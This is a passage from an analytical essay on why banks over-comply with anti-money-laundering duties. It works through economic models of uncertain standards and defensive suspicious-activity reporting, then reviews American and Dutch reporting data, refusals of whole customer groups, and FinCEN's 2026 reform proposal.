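Effort continues to rise with uncertainty, peaking at about 342 when the standard deviation is 242. It then falls to roughly 150 before dropping to zero at a standard deviation of about 396. In the last row of the table, 100 units of effort would reduce the expected penalty by only 79, and larger amounts do no better, so the firm makes no effort and risks the penalty.

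That row is a little artificial, because a normal curve this wide gives a 42% chance of a standard below zero. But the firm would still do nothing if the standard were equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2,000, because each unit of effort would cost 1 and save only 0.5.

Calfee and Craswell's own equations measure harmful behaviour instead of effort. One of their examples is a railway whose sparks can set fire to neighbouring fields. Running more trains, or spending less on spark arresters, benefits the railway and burns more crops. In their main version, a railway that breaks the standard pays for all the harm, H, and q is the chance that a court finds it liable. At the level of risk that is best for society, the railway's incentive to cause a little more harm is

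(1 − q) × H′ − q′ × H,

where H′ and q′ are the rates at which harm and the chance of liability rise with the risk. The railway may escape liability, so it bears only part of any extra harm, which encourages carelessness. But a little more care also reduces its chance of having to pay anything at all, and this encourages excess. When the total harm is large and rises slowly, the second effect wins and the railway is too careful.

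Calfee and Craswell show that firms are quite likely to over-comply even when the possible standards are spread evenly around the right level, so that courts are as likely to be too strict as too lenient. Under-compliance is most likely when the right level of care would almost eliminate the risk. They also find that firms that dislike risk tend further towards over-compliance.

Much of this depends on the jump in the penalty at the standard, since a firm that misses by one unit pays the same 1,000 as a firm that made no effort. Calfee and Craswell compare this with a penalty that covers only the harm beyond what the standard allowed. Under that penalty, a near miss costs almost nothing and firms never over-comply. They do too little, because they might escape liability. Multiplying the penalty by one over the probability of liability corrects this. In the example above, a firm at 100 has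 an even chance of liability, so the multiplier is 2. If it pays 2 for each unit by which it falls short, it will choose exactly 100 whether the standard deviation is 5 or 500.

Reducing a flat penalty is less reliable. Calfee and Craswell's formula for the best flat penalty, which divides the marginal harm by the marginal probability of punishment, gives about 50 when the standard deviation is 20. But the formula only finds the point at which one more unit of effort pays for itself. Faced with a penalty of 50, this firm would do nothing, since paying 50 is cheaper than spending 100 on an even chance of avoiding it. In fact, no flat penalty makes it choose 100. Below about 139 it makes no effort, and at 140 it jumps to about 129. (The formula can work if each unit of care costs more than the last.)

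For a bank, this favours penalties that grow with the size of the failure. FATF's advice to distinguish isolated faults from systemic ones partly achieves this, although a supervisor would struggle to measure how far a bank had underestimated the furniture importer's risk.

### Crying wolf

Uncertainty about the customer can have a similar effect even when the legal duty is clear. Suppose a bank must report every payment that is money laundering. It never knows for certain which payments those are, so it has to choose how suspicious a payment must look before reporting it.

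A simplified version of the choice has only four quantities. The bank thinks there is a probability p that a payment is laundering. Filing a report costs c. If the bank stays silent about a payment that is laundering, the authorities discover it with probability d and fine the bank F. Silence therefore has an expected cost of p × d × F, and the bank reports any payment whose probability is above

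p* = c / (d × F).

If filing a report costs $100, the detection probability is 10% and the fine is $1 million, the bank reports any payment with more than a 0.1% chance of being laundering. If the fine rises to $10 million, the cut-off drops to 0.01%, and at least 999 in 1,000 of the additional payments it reports are innocent.

The authorities respond to the reports they receive, although the formula treats their behaviour as fixed. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts 2006) built the first formal model of money-laundering enforcement around that response. In the model, a bank can pay to monitor a transfer, which gives it an imperfect signal of whether the transfer is laundering, and then decides whether to report it. The government sees only whether the bank reported, because a short form cannot convey everything the bank knows. It then decides how thoroughly to investigate, and each increase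 in thoroughness costs more than the last. If the government proves laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank, but it never fines a bank for reporting an innocent transfer.

An invented example shows how the model works. Of 1,000 transfers, 100 are laundering, and the bank's signal is right 90% of the time, so the bank sees a warning sign on 90 criminal transfers and 90 innocent ones. If it reports only those 180, a reported transfer has a 50% chance of being laundering and an unreported one about 1.2%. Suppose that, given the cost of investigation, the government does best when its chance of uncovering the truth about a transfer equals the chance that the transfer is laundering.

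- With no reports, the government investigates every transfer at 10% and catches 10 launderers.
- With reports on the 180 suspicious transfers, it investigates those at 50% and catches 45.
- With reports on all 1,000 transfers, it is back to 10% for each and catches 10.

Reporting everything therefore gives the government no more information than reporting nothing, and the bank has also paid for the monitoring and the forms.

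The bank's behaviour depends on the fine. Suppose monitoring costs $10 per transfer and filing a report costs $100. If the fine is below about $3,100, the bank doesn't monitor. Between about $3,100 and $25,500, the model has no stable outcome in which both sides stick to one choice. Between about $25,500 and $672,000, the bank monitors and reports only suspicious transfers. Above that range, it reports everything. As fines rise from zero, prosecutions first increase and then fall back to where they started. Takáts calls this an "Information Laffer curve", after the curve on which raising tax rates eventually reduces tax revenue.

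Fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful, although this result looks odd. When the harm is greater, the government investigates more, including transfers that nobody reported. A bank that doesn't report a transfer is then more likely to be fined, even if the size of the fine stays the same. If the government doubled its investigation of unreported transfers in the example, the highest fine that avoids blanket reporting would halve to about $336,000. Takáts therefore thinks that American lawmakers made an understandable mistake when they responded to the attacks of September 2001 by increasing both investigations and fines.

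The most direct remedy in the model is to lower the fines. Takáts also suggests a safe harbour, in which supervisors promise not to fine banks with good reporting records for a set period, and a fee for each report. The fee charges the bank for the attention that a weak report takes away from stronger ones. In the simplified formula, a $900 fee raises the cost of a report to $1,000 and moves the cut-off under a $10 million fine from 0.01% back to 0.1%. Because the fee is meant to discourage weak reports, governments could return the money to the industry as a whole.

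If monitoring a transfer in the example cost more than $720, only a fee would work, because any fine large enough to make the bank monitor would also make it report everything. But a government that added a fee without checking that its fines were still high enough could stop the bank from monitoring altogether. With monitoring at $10, the $900 fee would raise the lowest fine that keeps the bank monitoring from $25,500 to about $173,000.

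Takáts advises uncertain officials to err towards low fines because, in the model, having no reports is better than having blanket reports. This advice depends partly on measuring success by prosecutions. *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?* (dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022) also considers deterrence. In its model, criminals respond to the difference between a launderer's chance of being reported and an honest customer's. Suppose a bank reports 60% of launderers and 1% of honest customers, then loosens its test and reports 85% and 10%. It now makes ten times as many false reports, but the difference has grown from 59 to 75 percentage points, so laundering is less attractive. If the bank reported everyone, the difference would fall to zero.

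Some over-reporting can therefore be useful, which Takáts's comparison of the extremes leaves out. But the model of dalla Pellegrina and colleagues assumes that honest customers whom a bank reports face the same expected sanction as guilty ones, and that seems unlikely if the authorities investigate at all carefully.

### What a needless check costs the bank

Both explanations rely on the same imbalance. A missed crime can bring a fine, but an unnecessary check costs the bank little more than staff time. All 13 findings in the British and American cases above concerned a bank that had done too little. Dalla Pellegrina and colleagues describe the same imbalance in Italy, where banks face severe sanctions for failing to report laundering and no formal punishment for reporting too much.

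When a bank over-complies, other people bear much of the burden. The furniture importer waits weeks for an account, and an investigator reads a report about an ordinary payment. The bank will consider these burdens only if customers leave or somebody holds it responsible. FATF's 2025 revision and the American subpoenas about closed accounts are small steps toward holding banks responsible.

According to Baker and Raskolnikov's *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, greater uncertainty makes a firm more likely to exceed the law's requirements by a wide margin, which gains it nothing, and also more likely to fall short, which hurts it. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's 2017 summary of their work, which has the same title, adds that legal uncertainty harms firms when larger violations are more likely to attract enforcement.

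This helps explain why large companies lobby for clear rules and even accept stricter ones to get them. In the table above, a firm facing a standard deviation of 50 expects to pay 223 in effort and penalties, so it would be better off with a fixed rule that demanded 200, twice the average standard. The fixed rule would lower the firm's costs without removing the wasted effort, so firms' support for a clear rule is weak evidence that the rule is set at the right level.

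A clearer standard would reduce over-compliance in Calfee and Craswell's model, because the firm would know how much compliance is enough. It might not in Takáts's model, where the bank is unsure whether a given transfer is laundering. Even with a precise definition of laundering, the bank would report weak cases if the fine for failing to report a real one were high enough. According to Takáts, lawmakers have also left "suspicion" vague on purpose, so that criminals cannot learn how to stay just below the threshold for a report.

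### Managing the risk of blame

The models treat a bank as a single decision-maker, but its analysts and managers have their own reasons for caution. In his lecture *The Risk Management of Everything* (Power, 2004), the accounting professor Michael Power distinguished between primary and secondary risk. For an auditor, the primary risk is that a company's accounts are materially wrong, and the secondary risk is that the auditor loses money or reputation as a result. Power argued that professions, companies and governments were spending a growing share of their effort on secondary risk.

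For the importer's bank, the primary risk is that criminals move money through the importer's account, and the secondary risk is that somebody blames the bank or the analyst who approved the account. Stopping a launderer reduces both risks, but some work reduces only the second. For example, an analyst might correctly decide within five minutes to close an alert, then protect herself by writing a four-page note explaining why. She may lose her job if she wrongly closes an alert, but the bank pays for the wasted time if she escalates one unnecessarily. She therefore has reason to be more cautious than even a bank worried about blame would want.

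Power thought that internal control systems reinforced this behaviour. They leave a paper trail and assign responsibility for each step, so staff start to worry about being seen to break the procedure as well as about the original danger. Organisations also make their procedures more cautious to guard against partly imagined legal risks. And because they worry about their reputation, they find it hard to dismiss anything as too small to matter, since even a minor fine can do disproportionate damage.

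He used money laundering as one of his examples. The press expected British accountants and lawyers to file a wave of "defensive" reports under new regulations to manage their own exposure. Jensen, Hansen and Rose (2025), in *Are Higher Suspicious Transaction Report Volumes Associated with More Future Money-Laundering Convictions?*, mention that anti-money-laundering officers at several banks still used the term "defensive reports" in conversation with them.

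Avoiding blame makes sense for each of these people, which is why Power thought no firm or profession could easily change course alone. A bank that cut its paperwork while its competitors kept theirs would look careless after the next scandal. Supervisors are in a similar position, because the public is more likely to blame them for a bank that let criminals in than for one that turned honest customers away.

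He wanted "safe havens for judgement", meaning that the public would accept that a professional can make a reasonable decision that later proves wrong. Professionals would still have to account for their decisions, and outright rogues would still face consequences. Takáts's safe harbour is a narrower and more practical version of this idea, since it protects a bank for a fixed period based on its record.

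Power's argument is harder to test than the models. He based part of it on what he called an impressionistic reading of old accountancy magazines, and he gave no measure of how much effort had moved from primary to secondary risk. He also conceded that the distinction can look artificial for a company whose main asset is its reputation. A bank's file note may address both kinds of risk, and an outsider usually cannot tell which one the author had in mind.

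### When firms do too little

The simplified reporting formula leaves out the customer's value to the bank. Suppose that a report usually leads the bank to close the account, and that the customer brings in $20,000 of profit. With the $1 million fine and 10% detection probability used earlier, the cut-off becomes

(100 + 20,000) / 100,000 = 20.1%.

The bank would now report an unprofitable customer with a 0.2% chance of being a launderer, but not a valuable one with a 15% chance. The same fine can therefore produce too many reports about small accounts and too few about large ones. The average number of reports per customer could look reasonable despite both errors.

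Competition can make this worse. In *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (Ni, Zheng and Birge, 2026), banks share what their detection systems have learned without sharing the underlying transactions. Every bank benefits from accurate information, but each bears its own compliance costs and may lose business by flagging risky customers. Banks therefore have an incentive to understate the risks they see and rely on the others. If competition is strong enough, the shared system becomes less accurate than what each bank could have built honestly on its own.

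Ni and colleagues estimated the effect in simulations using synthetic data. When each bank worked alone, society obtained 54% of the best achievable benefit. Compulsory sharing raised this only to 56%, whereas rewarding banks for accurate predictions raised it to 87%. Such rewards remove the asymmetry because a bank loses part of its reward for exaggerating a risk as well as for understating it. But banks can be rewarded this way only after somebody has established which transactions were criminal, and banks rarely get that information currently.

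Weak detection has a more straightforward effect, which is to reduce the incentive to comply. If the chance of discovery in the simplified formula fell from 10% to 0.1%, the cut-off under a $1 million fine would rise from 0.1% to 10%. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes a similar calculation for a company handling personal data in India. Compliance costs the company 100 million rupees a year, and a breach that the regulator detects and punishes costs it 3.5 billion rupees in penalties and lost reputation. Complying is worthwhile if the chance that a breach happens and is punished is above 2.9%. The fines are already large compared with the cost of complying, so the regulator's ability to detect breaches matters more than raising the fines.

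That calculation gives the company only two choices, to comply or not, so it cannot show over-compliance. It does show why a harsh law may have little effect if nobody enforces it. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025) reaches the same result for repeated audits. If the authority cannot audit often enough, every firm that would comply only out of self-interest breaks the rules.

There are signs that some banks do too little. Severe and long-running failures at banks led Spagnolo and Nyreröd, in *Money Laundering and Whistleblowers* (2021), to consider paying whistleblowers out of fines and recovered assets, which would raise the chance of detection without more inspectors. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) found that Italian banks filed more reports after inspections, and that the increase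 was not limited to low-quality reports. At least some of those banks had probably been reporting too little. A risk-based system also does not always lead to "crying wolf", or excessive reporting. Unger and van Waarden, in *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data* (2009), say this did not happen in the Netherlands.

A single bank can also make both mistakes at once, because x in Calfee and Craswell's model stands for many kinds of work. A bank has good reason to collect more documents than it needs, because examiners notice missing documents more easily than badly set monitoring thresholds. Fixing the thresholds may also mean paying for hundreds more investigations, so the bank can economise on monitoring while it keeps adding documents to its customer files.

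## How much defensive compliance is there?

To measure defensive compliance, a researcher would have to find reports, file notes or refusals that the firm itself thought the risk didn't warrant. If a bank honestly but wrongly suspects the furniture importer, its report is mistaken but not defensive. Banks seldom record whether they thought the risk warranted what they did, so most of the evidence is indirect. There is a good deal of it on reporting, less on refusing customers and very little on paperwork.

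### Reports filed to be safe

The complaint is more than twenty years old. In *Remarks of William J. Fox* (2004), Fox, the director of FinCEN, which receives the reports, told bankers and lawyers that American banks were reporting more and more activity that "really is not suspicious", and called this "defensive filing". He thought banks were justifiably afraid of looking soft on money laundering or terrorism after a run of large penalties, including a $40 million forfeiture in Mississippi for missing and inaccurate reports. He also blamed examiners, some of whom reportedly judged a bank by how many reports similar-sized banks filed, a practice the American examination manual warned them against the following year. Fox gave no figures, but his complaint deserves some weight because his own agency had imposed some of the penalties.

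The most direct evidence is a few admissions from banks and credit unions. For *Bank Secrecy Act* (2018), the U.S. Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, interviewed 19 banks that operate near the Mexican border. Some of the bankers said they had filed reports to avoid criticism from examiners, not because they found the activity suspicious. Other banks and credit unions had said the same in an earlier review. GAO did not say how many, so the admissions show that defensive reports exist but not how common they are.

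The number of reports has grown. Unger and van Waarden quote official figures of 163,000 reports from American banks in 2000 and 649,000 in 2007. For 2025, Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) gives more than 2.19 million from banks, savings associations and credit unions, about 13 times the figure for 2000. Across all firms, including casinos and money transmitters, reports rose from 4.3 million in fiscal 2022 to 4.8 million in fiscal 2025, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Forvis Mazars gives only 4.1 million for all firms in calendar 2025, and the three-month difference between the fiscal and calendar years probably can't explain the gap. Ten firms sent about 45% of the reports in fiscal 2024, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024* (2025), so a change of policy at one or two of them could move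 the national total.

Two studies have tried to work out whether growth of this kind is excessive. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Acceleration in Suspicious Activity Reporting Warrants Another Look* extended the pre-2001 trend and estimated that banks would have filed about 600,000 reports in 2014. They filed 927,000, or 55% more. The Patriot Act of 2001 had not widened the range of activity that banks had to report, so something else must have changed. The Center suggested as possible explanations worries about reputation, tougher regulators, natural growth in reportable transactions, or banks reporting to be safe, but said it could not tell from the data which was right. The baseline is also unreliable, because suspicious activity reports began only in 1996 and the trend therefore covers just the first few years of a new system.

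Takáts compared his model with American data up to 2004, though he called the evidence scattered. Estimates of the amount laundered were steady at about 8% of GDP, while fines on firms and individuals rose about sixfold between 1996 and 2001. The number of reports banks filed grew by about 20,000 a year from 1997 to 2000 and by about 44,500 a year from 2001 to 2004. Federal money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. The model predicts this combination of more reports and fewer prosecutions when fines are too high. But by his account, FinCEN started fining firms for neglecting these reports only in 2002, three years after prosecutions peaked, and prosecutors may have had other priorities after September 2001.

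### Why a rising count proves little

Suppose a bank has L customers who launder money and H honest ones, and reports a share a of the first group and b of the second. The number of reports is

N = aL + bH.

A bank with 1,000 launderers and 99,000 honest customers files 1,490 reports if it reports 50% of the launderers and 1% of the honest customers. If the number of launderers doubles and the total number of customers stays the same, it files 1,980. If crime is unchanged but the bank becomes more nervous and reports 1.5% of honest customers, it files 1,985. Launderers account for about half of the reports when crime rises and a quarter when the bank becomes more nervous, but an outsider who sees only the total cannot tell which has happened. Better software can raise the share of launderers reported, the share of honest customers reported, or both.

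Legal duties have changed as well. Harari and colleagues attribute the sharp rise in reports to broader reporting criteria and to growing awareness, especially after record fines. Because the two changes came close together, the total number of reports does not show how much each contributed.

Dutch statistics show how much such changes can affect a total. Firms in the Netherlands report "unusual" transactions, and a government agency, FIU-the Netherlands, decides which of them are suspicious. According to its *2025 Annual review* (2026), credit card companies filed 10,771 reports in 2023, more than 420,000 in 2024 and about 191,000 in 2025. The 2024 jump came from an instruction by the Dutch central bank, DNB, to report all forms of fraud, including past cases. Reports from crypto firms fell from 578,312 in 2024 to 327,826 in 2025, mainly because new European law removed a fixed reporting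 threshold and let many foreign firms report elsewhere. Banks also count differently, so one may report a fraud of 100 payments as a single transaction while another reports all 100.

The national total fell from 3.5 million in 2024 to just over 3 million in 2025, but this does not show that Dutch firms had become less defensive. About half of the transactions reported in 2025 had no direct link to the Netherlands.

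### The Dutch exception

Older Dutch figures are more informative because they cover a change from fixed rules towards judgement. In 2005 the Netherlands raised the threshold above which banks had to report certain transactions from €10,000 to €15,000. It also told firms to report anything they had reason to connect with money laundering or terrorist financing. Unger and van Waarden found that, excluding money transfers, reports fell from 50,631 in 2005 to 25,093 in 2007, while American banks filed more every year. Dutch banks filed only 5,900 reports in 2007, and the agency judged 48% of them suspicious. Money-laundering convictions rose from 113 in 2004 to 427 in 2007.

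Unger and van Waarden attribute the contrast to differences in punishment and legal culture. American banks had recently paid between $24 million and $80 million for failing to report. The maximum Dutch penalty was €150,000, and in most cases that reached a prosecutor, the firm paid between €175 and €11,250. Dutch officials had also worked out the new reporting criteria with the industries concerned. A Dutch bank therefore had much less to fear from misjudging a transaction.

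The paper's own figures show large weaknesses in the comparison. Money transfers made up 88% of Dutch reports in 2007, and the total including them rose to 214,040, partly because two large transfer companies had come under the reporting duty. The higher threshold for banks would have reduced reports even if banks' judgement had not changed. The Netherlands had made money laundering a separate offence only in 2001, so convictions would probably have risen anyway. The Dutch case shows that a vaguer duty need not produce a flood of reports from banks, but it is weaker evidence that the vaguer duty caused the fall.

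Dutch banks later became more cautious. DNB has since described a sharp rise in their reports and stricter policies on accepting and dropping customers. DNB's enforcement powers had expanded over the years, which fits the view that the banks' earlier, more relaxed approach depended on mild enforcement.

Even so, reports based on judgement still seem to be more useful than those based on fixed thresholds. FIU-the Netherlands received 60% of its 2025 reports under thresholds and 40% because a firm suspected something. Of the 92,043 transactions it declared suspicious that year, about 87% came from the second group. A report based on suspicion was therefore roughly

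(0.87 / 0.40) / (0.13 / 0.60) ≈ 10

times as likely to end up in an investigator's file. The calculation is rough, because the agency may declare a transaction suspicious long after receiving the report, and it finds reports that explain a suspicion easier to use. But if many of the judgement-based reports are defensive, they are still a better source than the ones firms file automatically.

### How many reports get used

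If banks file many reports on activity they don't think is suspicious, one would expect few of the reports to prompt follow-up from investigators. The most quoted figure comes from *Getting to Effectiveness*, a 2018 study by the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks. The study surveyed 19 of the institute's members, the smallest with about $50 billion in assets. In 2017 these banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed more than 640,000 suspicious activity reports. At the banks that kept track, a median of 4% of the reports led to follow-up inquiries from investigators. Greg Baer put the share at under 10% when he described the industry's complaints to a Senate committee in January 2018 (*Testimony of Greg Baer*).

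The sponsor wants lighter duties, and the sample leaves out small banks and those that keep no record. A bigger problem is that investigators can use a report without contacting the bank. FinCEN counted more than 63.9 million searches of its data in fiscal 2025. That year, 11.7% of the investigations opened by the criminal branch of the Internal Revenue Service began with a filing under the Bank Secrecy Act, usually a suspicious activity report.

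These figures don't contradict the industry's, which count reports rather than cases. In the FBI's programme for complex financial crime, 38.8% of active investigations had a link to a suspicious activity report or a cash report. Yet the programme's subjects appeared in only 14,167 suspicious activity reports that year, or about 0.3% of the national total. Other programmes and agencies used other reports, but the database can clearly be valuable to investigators even if they never look at most of it. FinCEN does have an interest in showing that its data are useful.

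A low rate of use would not prove that the reports were defensive either, because a reasonable suspicion often turns out to be wrong. Investigators may also lack the time to follow up good reports. Brookings' *What the FinCEN leaks reveal about the ongoing war on dirty money* estimates that FinCEN's staff grew by only about 70% between 2001 and 2020, while bank reports had quadrupled since 2003. That left about 4,000 bank reports a year for each employee. Germany's Financial Intelligence Unit received a record number of reports in 2025 but passed on significantly fewer analyses, according to PayTechLaw's *FIU Annual Report 2025* (2026).

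Investigators do complain about the volume of reports. In *SAR Quality Over Quantity* (2026), by the law firm Adams and Reese, a manager in the tax service's criminal branch describes teams that must sort through thousands of reports a month in large districts. The article blames defensive filing mainly on fear of examiners. It also warns that a burst of weak reports after a penalty can look like a sign of poor controls, so defensive filing may not protect the bank.

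### Lax banks can file more reports

High report counts may have a different cause. Gao, Pacelli and colleagues argue in *Dirty Money* that some banks file more reports because they have more criminal customers. In their model, a strict reporting policy protects a bank from fines but drives away customers with something to hide. A bank with low profits has more reason to relax the policy and keep their business, and criminals learn which banks are lax.

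Suppose a strict bank has 100 launderers as customers and reports 60% of them, while a lax bank attracts 300 and reports 30%. The lax bank files 90 reports and the strict bank 60, so judging caution by the number of reports would make the lax bank look more cautious.

Gao and colleagues tested this with American data by county. Banks filed more reports per head in counties where they competed harder for deposits, earned less or had less capital. A one-standard-deviation increase in the concentration of the local banking market was associated with 11% to 16% fewer reports. To test for causation, they used the shale gas boom, which brought unexpected deposits to some banks that also had branches in other states. Reports fell in the distant counties where those banks operated. Drilling in one state should have little effect on crime in another, so the banks' finances are the likelier explanation.

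They also tested whether banks file to protect themselves. They reasoned that if the extra reports were only protection against fines, a high count would not predict later violations. A high count did predict them. This is good evidence that the extra reports are not all noise. It is weaker evidence against defensive filing, because a bank that knows its controls are weak has the most reason to file defensively and is also the most likely to be penalised later.

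The study also cannot detect anything that affected all the banks in a state at once, because it compares changes in one county with changes in others in the same state and year. If a huge fine frightened every American bank into filing 20% more reports, the comparison would not show the increase. The study can therefore explain why some banks file more than others, but much less of the national rise in filings since 2000.

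### Paperwork and extra checks

Paperwork is harder to measure than reporting because most of it never leaves the bank. FATF's decision in 2025 to require countries to encourage simplified measures suggests that firms were using them less than it wanted, but the decision was a policy judgement, not a count. A useful count would show how many customers a bank had rated low-risk and what share of them went through the full checks anyway. Even this would include some banks that were not being defensive, because one procedure for everybody can be cheaper than two.

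In 2024 the Bank Policy Institute told FinCEN that a suspicious activity report took American banks 21.41 hours on average, compared with FinCEN's estimate of 1.98 hours, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Second in a Two-Part Series on the Utility of BSA Filings*. Bank Policy Institute (2024) explains that each bank surveyed divided the yearly hours of all its staff who worked on these reports by the number it filed. The average therefore includes time spent on alerts that led to no report. In the group's 2017 figures, banks reviewed 25 alerts for every report, so at an assumed half an hour each, the alerts alone would take 12.5 hours per report. The survey may well be a better guide than FinCEN's estimate to how much work the system requires, but it does not show how much of that work the banks considered pointless.

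The banking industry blames examiners for some defensive compliance. Williams's *Banks Criticize Slow Pace of AML Act Implementation* reports that the Bank Policy Institute complained to lawmakers that demands for auditable results had produced a "check-the-box, documentation-focused regime". The complaint is directly about defensive compliance, but the Institute is an interested party.

The Dutch government has accepted part of the complaint. The Dutch Ministry of Finance (2025) told parliament in November that its new approach to money laundering mainly aimed to reduce burdens on honest citizens and businesses and to raise barriers for criminals. Ministries were meeting the large banks, DNB, prosecutors and others every month to work on it. The letter is good evidence that the government thinks the burden is too heavy, but it doesn't show how much of that burden comes from the law, from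 supervisors or from the banks' own caution.

The length of a file is also a poor measure of defensive compliance. The investigator in the article by Adams and Reese wants banks to note briefly what they considered and why they found the activity suspicious, and the same note would protect the bank in an examination.

### Refusing whole groups of customers

The best survey on refusals is in the same 2018 GAO report. The survey asked a nationally representative sample of 406 banks about the years 2014 to 2016. The sample included all 115 banks that operated near the border in Arizona, California, New Mexico and Texas. The weighted response rate was 46.5%, so banks with a grievance may be over-represented.

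About 80% of the border banks had closed accounts for reasons related to money-laundering risk. Most of those closures may not have been defensive. The most common reason, which 93% of these banks gave, was that they had filed suspicious activity reports on the account, and 80% cited customers who had not answered questions adequately.

The answers about whole types of customer are more informative about supervisors. About three-quarters of the border banks restricted or refused accounts for money services businesses (which transfer money or change currency) and for foreign companies. The table gives their reasons and those of banks elsewhere in the country.

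| Reason for restricting or refusing accounts | Border banks | Other banks |
|---|---|---|
| The type of customer was outside the bank's risk tolerance | 88% | 82% |
| The type of customer drew heavier oversight from regulators | 80% | 74% |
| The bank could not manage the risk | 69% | 77% |

GAO says only that the 80% figure could indicate "derisking", its term for limiting services or dropping customers for reasons that include avoiding perceived regulatory concerns. The figure doesn't mean that regulators caused four-fifths of the refusals, because banks could give several reasons and the estimates have margins of error of up to about 14 percentage points. Nor does it mean that banks were unsure what regulators wanted. A bank may know exactly which checks its examiners expect for a currency exchange business and decide that the account isn't worth the cost.

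Some of the interviews come closer to the definition of defensive compliance. One bank had stopped serving money services businesses because it wanted its regulator to think well of it. Another felt pressure to close accounts because of its examiners' specific concerns, though it would have preferred to rely on its own risk assessment. Others worried about the size of the penalties. Bankers said many banks had dropped cross-border businesses after HSBC, a British bank, had to pay more than $1.9 billion in 2012. One bank stayed out of a border town because it feared a penalty for mistakes there could shut it down.

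Defensive reports can also lead to refusals. Three of the 19 banks generally closed an account automatically after a set number of suspicious activity reports, from one to four depending on the bank. Some banks in the region admitted filing reports without real suspicion, so a customer could in principle lose an account even though its bank never really suspected it. This could easily happen to a company that imports fruit and vegetables. Such companies often pay Mexican farmers by wire, and the farmers may withdraw the money in cash at once to pay their workers, which looks suspicious to anyone who doesn't know the trade.

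Banks closed few accounts relative to the number they held. Two very large banks accounted for most of the closures reported for 2016, and these came to less than half a percent of those two banks' accounts. But the figures exclude customers whom banks refused to take on. GAO also found that banks were more likely to close branches in counties with many suspicious activity reports, though it could not separate the effect of compliance work from that of crime. Six of the ten banks it asked about branch closures said compliance had played no part.

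### Vague duties or large fines

A bank's uncertainty about the standard is hard to separate from its fear of the penalty. American banks have had to decide for themselves what counts as "suspicious" since 1996, so the vagueness of the duty alone cannot explain why reports grew faster after 2001. Rising fines or closer examination could explain it.

The Dutch change of 2005 comes closest to separating the effect of an unclear duty from that of severe punishment. The duty became vaguer while the fines stayed small, and banks filed fewer reports. This suggests that an unclear duty produces defensive reports mainly when missing something is severely punished, as the economic models would also predict. But the evidence covers only one country over about two years, and the threshold changed midway.

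The Italian study of inspections separates the effect of supervision from most other causes. Gara and colleagues compared how reporting changed at banks after on-site inspections with how it changed at other banks, so national trends in crime or law should largely cancel out. The increase in reports was clearest when the authorities intervened after the inspection. But an inspection can both frighten a bank and teach it what the supervisor expects, and the comparison cannot separate these effects.

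Banks have named uncertainty as a separate problem. GAO cites a 2015 speech by Nathan Sheets, a senior Treasury official, about why banks were closing the accounts of foreign banks and money services businesses. Banks had complained to the Treasury about the cost of compliance, uncertainty over what supervisors would consider appropriate due diligence, and the penalties for getting it wrong. Sheets also described a gap between the standards supervisors said they applied and what banks believed those standards were. Banks added this perceived risk to the expected cost of a new customer, which could outweigh the profit.

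## Can the standard be made clearer without going back to rules?

Banks over-comply because they don't know what the supervisor will accept and because missing a crime can cost them far more than doing a needless check. Reformers have proposed at least six remedies, which address different parts of this problem.

| Remedy | What changes for the bank | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Higher bar for enforcement | Small failures no longer bring serious action | Uncertainty, if nobody defines the bar |
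| Safe harbour for documented judgement | A reasoned decision is safe even if it proves wrong | The temptation to write for the file |
| Published scoring method | The bank can work out the expected answer | Whether that answer is right |
| Feedback on reports | The bank learns which suspicions were useful | What the supervisor will accept |
| One lead authority | Fewer conflicting demands | How strict that authority is |
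| Penalty for needless burden | Extra checks cost the bank something | The fine for doing too little |

Under a higher bar, the supervisor considers how bad the failure was, while under a safe harbour it considers how the bank reached its decision, as in Power's "safe havens for judgement", or the bank's record, as Takáts proposed.

Punishing only serious failures can lead firms to take too much care or too little, depending on how clearly the authorities describe what counts as serious. The invented firm used earlier to illustrate Calfee and Craswell's model faced a penalty of 1,000 and a standard centred on 100, which was also the right level of effort for society. With a standard deviation of 20, it chose 149. Suppose the authorities now punish only serious failures, so the level below which the firm pays the penalty is centred on 60. If the firm is as uncertain as before, it chooses 109,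 which is much closer to the right level. If the new threshold is so vague that the standard deviation rises to about 42, the firm goes back to 149, and at 50 it chooses 162. If the firm knows exactly where the threshold is, it chooses 60, which is too little.

Feedback reduces the bank's uncertainty about its customers. If police told the bank that they had used three of its 40 reports on furniture importers, and why, it could adjust its ratings and stop filing the weakest kind of report. The bank still wouldn't know whether an examiner would accept the new ratings.

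A penalty for needless burden addresses the imbalance directly, but someone has to show that a check was needless, which is as hard as showing that a rating was wrong. Takáts's fee on every report avoids that problem because nobody has to judge individual reports, though it also discourages some useful ones.

### The American proposal of April 2026

The United States has drafted a combination of these remedies. Congress said in a January 2021 law that banks should direct more attention and resources to higher-risk customers than to lower-risk ones. FinCEN tried to put this into its regulations in 2024, but in its draft it only asked banks to take higher and lower risks into account. Commenters objected that examiners could still penalise a bank for moving staff away from low-risk work, and FinCEN abandoned the draft.

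FinCEN issued a new proposal on 7 April 2026, *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026), which uses the wording Congress chose. The OCC, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the National Credit Union Administration published a parallel proposal for the institutions they supervise on the same day, according to Gibson Dunn's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Fundamentally Reform Financial Institution Programs* (2026).

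FinCEN wants to reduce defensive compliance by relieving firms of the need, "real or perceived", to do excessive work purely to protect themselves from supervisors. The draft covers about 369,000 businesses of eleven types, including casinos and jewellers, but its limits on supervisors and on penalties apply only to the roughly 9,000 banks and credit unions.

Under the draft, a bank has an "effective" programme if it both establishes and maintains one. To establish a programme, it needs four things: policies and controls, independent testing, a responsible officer based in the United States, and staff training. The policies and controls must be "reasonably designed" to do the following:

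- identify, assess and document the bank's risks;
- update the assessment promptly after any change that the bank "knows or has reason to know" significantly alters those risks;
- reduce the risks, partly by giving higher-risk customers more attention and resources than lower-risk ones;
- carry out continuing customer due diligence.

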